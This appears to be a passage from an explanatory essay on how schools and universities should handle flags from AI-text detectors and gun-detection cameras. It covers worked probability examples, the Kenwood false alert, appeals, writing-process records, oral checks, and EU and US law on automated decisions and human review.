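Suppose a history course allows grammar checkers but bans AI drafting, and says so in the assignment. The marker gives an essay 64% and notes nothing odd, then opens the detector's report and finds a flag. As in the first essay example, one essay in ten is AI-written and about 90% of flags are correct.

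She sends the student the report and the rule and asks for any notes or drafts. She gives no penalty. The student's document history contains nine days of false starts and rewritten paragraphs.

Suppose that 70% of honest students can produce a history like this one, and that 5% of students who submitted AI text can too, perhaps because they retyped it in stages. Of the 890 flagged students in the example, 63 honest students and 40 who submitted AI text would have such a history. This lowers the chance that this student's essay is AI-written from 90% to 39%. The marker records her reasons and closes the case without changing the 64% figure.

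If the student had no history, the chance that the essay was AI-written would rise to 97%, since 760 students with AI-written essays and 27 honest students would be in that position. A panel that stopped there could say that cheating was much more likely than not, and it would punish all 27 honest students. Soon after submission, it should also ask how the student chose the topic and found the sources, and it should check the references. An invented source that the student cannot explain is evidence about this particular essay. If such evidence turns up, a panel that did not make the accusation hears the student's answer and gives written reasons. If none does, the case ends without a finding.

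### Why emergencies need a different balance

A university can wait two weeks for a student's drafts because the delay does little harm and brings better evidence. When a camera may have detected a gun, even a two-minute delay could matter, but sending armed officers to an innocent student could also kill someone.

A short check is worthwhile when the harm it prevents exceeds the harm of the delay. Let p be the chance that the gun is real, c the harm of a false armed response, q the share of false alerts that the check would stop, t its length in minutes, and h the harm of each minute's delay when the gun is real. Checking before sending anyone does less harm if

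$$(1-p)\,q\,c > p\,h\,t$$

Suppose a two-minute check stops 90% of false alerts, and each minute's delay in responding to a real threat does 50 times as much harm as a false armed response. Checking first is then better if fewer than about 0.9% of alerts are real. Above that rate, it is better to send police immediately. Nobody knows the true size of either harm, so a district can't calculate its policy this way, but the example shows why an alert that is nearly always false should be checked even in an emergency.

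Reviewers can often keep checking an alert while police are on their way. The officers would need to wait for the result before confronting anyone, unless they see a threat themselves. Sending a car to every alert would be too expensive in a district that receives thousands, so reviewers still have to discard the obvious mistakes before police are sent.

Under the Lawyers' Committee's stricter recommendations, school officials would have to confirm that the image shows a firearm before using an alert to summon police. That would have protected the student with the clarinet in Oviedo, but it could delay help when a real gun appears in a blurred picture. Sending police to an uncertain alert, with clear instructions to hold back, seems a better compromise.

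The committee's other recommendations deal with what happens after the review:

- The dispatch system should log cancellations automatically, and dispatchers should check an alert's status before they send officers.
- Dispatchers should tell officers when a call began with an AI alert.
- Nobody should override a cancellation unless the designated reviewers agree.
- Officers need individual grounds for suspecting each person they stop. An AI alert alone should not justify a search, and neither should standing near someone in the picture.
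- Officers should step in when they see a colleague violate someone's rights.

The committee, which represents the Kenwood students, cites no trial in which these measures worked, but most of the measures address a failure that the students allege or the inspector general found.

### The Kenwood alert under these safeguards

The table compares the events of October 20, 2025 with what should have happened.

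| Time | What happened | With the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Fifteen people receive the alert | Only the people who must review it receive it |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Reviewers cancel the alert, and the cancellation arrives as a separate message | The word "cancelled" covers the picture on every device, and the dispatch system records it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert, and the school resource officer calls the precinct | If she learns of the alert and still suspects a gun, she calls the reviewers, who look again with her |
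| After the call | Police respond to "a suspicious person with a weapon" | The precinct checks the alert's status and sends nobody |
| 7:23 p.m. | Officers arrive with guns drawn | If a car has already left, its officers know that reviewers cancelled the alert |

The resource officer called the local precinct, so a cancellation in a central dispatch system would have helped only if the precinct checked that system too. Police could also miss a cancellation if they relied on a screenshot, because it doesn't update. Each image should therefore carry an alert number, which police should look up before acting on a forwarded copy.

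The rule on overriding cancellations could delay the response to a real gun, because reviewers can be wrong and a principal who has to argue with them loses time. The rule should therefore apply only when someone has a new opinion about the same picture. Anyone who sees a gun or hears a shot has new evidence and should call the police directly, as they would without any software.

After the incident, the district would tell the families what the software had flagged and who had made each decision. It would remove from school and police records any suggestion that the students had carried a weapon, and add the alert to its published count of errors.

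### Appeals, records and published errors

An appeal protects a student only if someone new hears it and can reconsider the evidence. At Adelphi, the officer who had found Orion Newby responsible also rejected his appeal. A separate reviewer costs more, and small institutions may have to bring one in from elsewhere.

After a successful appeal, the institution should also correct every copy of the accusation. A finding may appear in a disciplinary file, on a transcript, in an email to a placement supervisor and, after a gun or threat alert, in a police report. If any copy is left uncorrected, a later panel may mistake it for an earlier offence. The institution needs to record where it sends an accusation so that it can send the correction to the same places.

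Published counts let outsiders judge whether flagging systems work. The Lawyers' Committee wants districts to report errors and outcomes publicly, and to involve families and students in deciding whether to use them. A useful report would give the number of items checked, flags raised, flags rejected at each stage, findings made and findings overturned, and how long it took to clear people. Outsiders could then estimate the false-positive rate and the precision. Successful appeals would still undercount false findings, because some innocent students never appeal.

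### Universities that drop detectors

Some universities have decided that safeguards are not enough. Vanderbilt and Australian Catholic University switched off Turnitin's AI detector, as described earlier. Indiana University's Kelley School of Business says detection tools are not approved because they are "highly unreliable", Goldbach reports. Bowdoin College's *The Case Against AI Detectors* (2026) gives four reasons why the college's Hastings Initiative does not support them. Major South African universities are also among those switching detectors off, according to the technology news site IT-Online, which quotes Mario Landman of the education company Advtech as saying the main reason is a lack of accuracy.

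The best commercial detectors are now more accurate than this suggests, at least on unedited English prose. Some of the older decisions may also have relied on a confusing figure. According to an article in Times Higher Education, Turnitin revised its false-positive rate from 1% to 4% in 2023, prompting many institutions, including Vanderbilt and Michigan State, to respond. But 4% was Turnitin's rate for single sentences, not for whole documents.

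There are still good reasons to drop a detector. A university may allow so much AI editing that a correct flag has little value, or know that its staff won't follow the safeguards. Switching the software off ends false flags immediately and costs nothing. But teachers will still suspect students, and the admissions officers described earlier were much less accurate than the detectors. A university that bans scores but still accepts accusations based on a teacher's impression of the writing style may treat honest students worse than before. Goldbach, who sells a competing product, calls switching off "a sensible retreat" but says it gives a professor no information about what the student learned.

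### Records of how a student writes

Writing-process software records a document as it is written. After a surge in essays that looked AI-generated, Rachael Zeleny, who directs the writing programme at the University of Baltimore, recommended that instructors use Brisk, a free app that tracks what students do as they write (Tiku, 2026, *These teachers fight AI cheating*).

Such a record can protect an honest student because it contains far more evidence than a finished essay. As Goldbach argues, a tool that only paraphrases can't fake it, since the tool produces only a finished text. But a student can still retype a chatbot's essay, and an AI agent that can operate a computer could type it with pauses and corrections.

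Records of a student's writing process can also produce false positives. Goldbach contrasts a student whose own work leaves a trail with one whose AI-written essay appears as a single "copy-and-paste event". An honest student who drafts elsewhere and pastes in the result would produce the same record. Goldbach gives no error rates, and a school should test this kind of software on honest students, as it would a detector. Constant recording may also make students anxious about writing a bad first draft. Recording does less harm if the student keeps the record and decides whether to share it.

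### Oral checks and redesigned assignments

A conversation can test whether students understand what they submitted. Speaking to each student in a class of 200 for 15 minutes would take 50 hours, more than a week's work for one examiner. Speaking to a random fifth of the class would take ten hours but leave most students unchecked.

Goldbach objects that oral exams favour people who think quickly and speak comfortably over those who think slowly and write well. Anxiety, disability or a second language can also make an honest student sound unprepared. Universities can reduce these problems by giving everyone the same questions, practice and adjustments. If every student has the conversation as part of the assignment, a poor answer lowers the student's mark for understanding, and nobody has to accuse them of cheating.

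Garland prefers to change the assignment. A teacher can grade drafts as well as the final essay, ask students to connect a theory with their own experience, or add an oral part. The university can also compare an essay with the student's earlier work, which partly makes up for an assessor not knowing how each student writes. This comparison can mislead because students improve and a lab report won't sound like a reflective essay, and it is useless if AI also wrote the earlier essays.

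Personal assignments make some students reveal more about their lives than they want to, and a chatbot can invent an experience for them to submit. Supervised writing is much better for confirming who wrote the text, but it leaves little time for research or revision. A course could test knowledge in a supervised exam and let students practise longer work in a take-home essay worth a small share of the mark. The teacher would then have less reason to investigate each essay, though a student who cheated would still gain something.

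### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, including AI "for monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests", in the text published by the Future of Life Institute. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply this category to both online and in-person exam monitoring.

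That category excludes plagiarism checks on homework and essays, because students do the work unsupervised and the check comes later. By the same reasoning, it would exclude an AI-text detector that a teacher runs on a take-home essay. It also excludes software that watches hallways for bullying, unless the software identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Gun detection on school cameras is excluded too, because it is not exam monitoring. Several of these excluded systems have led to serious accusations or police responses.

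Even some exam software may be exempt from high-risk classification. In one of the draft's examples, an invigilator becomes suspicious of a student and asks an AI system to confirm or deny the suspicion. The Commission would exempt this system because it only improves on something a person has already done. But this use is risky because confirmation bias may lead the invigilator to treat the system's agreement as independent proof. The exemption is also hard to reconcile with the draft's statement that education systems that profile people are always high-risk.

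The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) could still change. They say that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, the consultation closed on July 23, 2026, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year.

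The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the duties for exam monitoring until December 2, 2027. Systems on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly. However, makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design stays the same. An unchanged older product at a private university could therefore stay outside the rules.

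Schools are already banned from using AI to infer students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so exam software that claims to detect nervousness from a face would be very hard to justify. Makers of AI generators must also mark what their systems produce in a way that software can detect, which could help a school identify some fakes. Since December 2, 2026, this duty has also applied to generators that were on the market before August.

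The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, covers more of the systems that schools use. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions, such as when a law authorises the decision or the person explicitly consents. An automatic zero that makes a student lose their place could qualify. If a teacher looks at the system's score before the zero is given, the university can argue that the decision was not solely automated.

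A 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice weakens that argument. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for her. SCHUFA said it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. A detector company whose scores largely determine a university's findings is in a similar position. However, the ruling was about credit, and a court would still have to decide whether a misconduct finding has a serious enough effect for the same rule to apply.

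### What American law requires

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 22, but federal civil-rights laws forbid schools that receive federal money from discriminating by race, national origin or disability, whether or not they use software. In November 2024, the Education Department's Office for Civil Rights published guidance on how using AI could violate these laws. One example was a detector that made more mistakes on essays by students whose first language was not English.

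Guidance explains existing law and does not bind the courts. Enforcement has also become less likely for disparate impact, the kind of harm a detector usually causes. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to these cases, in which a practice hurts one group more without intent to discriminate. Individuals have been unable to sue over disparate impact under the main federal law on race and national origin in education since the Supreme Court decided *Alexander v. Sandoval* in 2001. A student who shows only that a detector flags her group more often may therefore have no federal claim. Disability law gives some students other claims, as in the University of Michigan lawsuit.

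A 2025 Ohio law required public school districts to adopt AI policies by July 2026, but a district can adopt one without specifying what evidence a teacher needs after a flag. Tennessee's law on threats of mass violence, described earlier, leaves schools little time for careful review.

The Lawyers' Committee supports a proposed federal AI Civil Rights Act. The act would require companies to assess civil-rights risks, including how false gun alerts could harm students, before anyone uses their systems. It would apply to private companies, so schools and police would need separate rules.

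### When the law requires a reviewer but not a good one

The AI Act comes closest to describing good human review. Article 14, which the 2026 amendments left unchanged, says that the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to remain aware of automation bias and to disregard or reverse the system's output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that human involvement is necessary to comply with the rules but doesn't stop a system from being classified as high-risk.

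Neither article specifies how many wrong flags a reviewer must catch or how much time to spend on each flag. Schools that use ordinary detectors have a separate duty to support their staff's understanding of AI, but under the 2026 amendments no one has to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy". Article 22 of the GDPR lets a person demand human intervention and contest a decision in some cases, but it sets no test for the person who intervenes. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes a little further, because its test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement".

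Green's objection to human oversight applies to all these rules, because an institution can appoint a qualified reviewer who still approves nearly every flag. A school or university could set a stricter standard in its own policy by repeating the planted-flag test described earlier every year and requiring reviewers to reject at least 36 of 40 false flags. It should plant some real cases too, since a reviewer could otherwise pass by rejecting everything.
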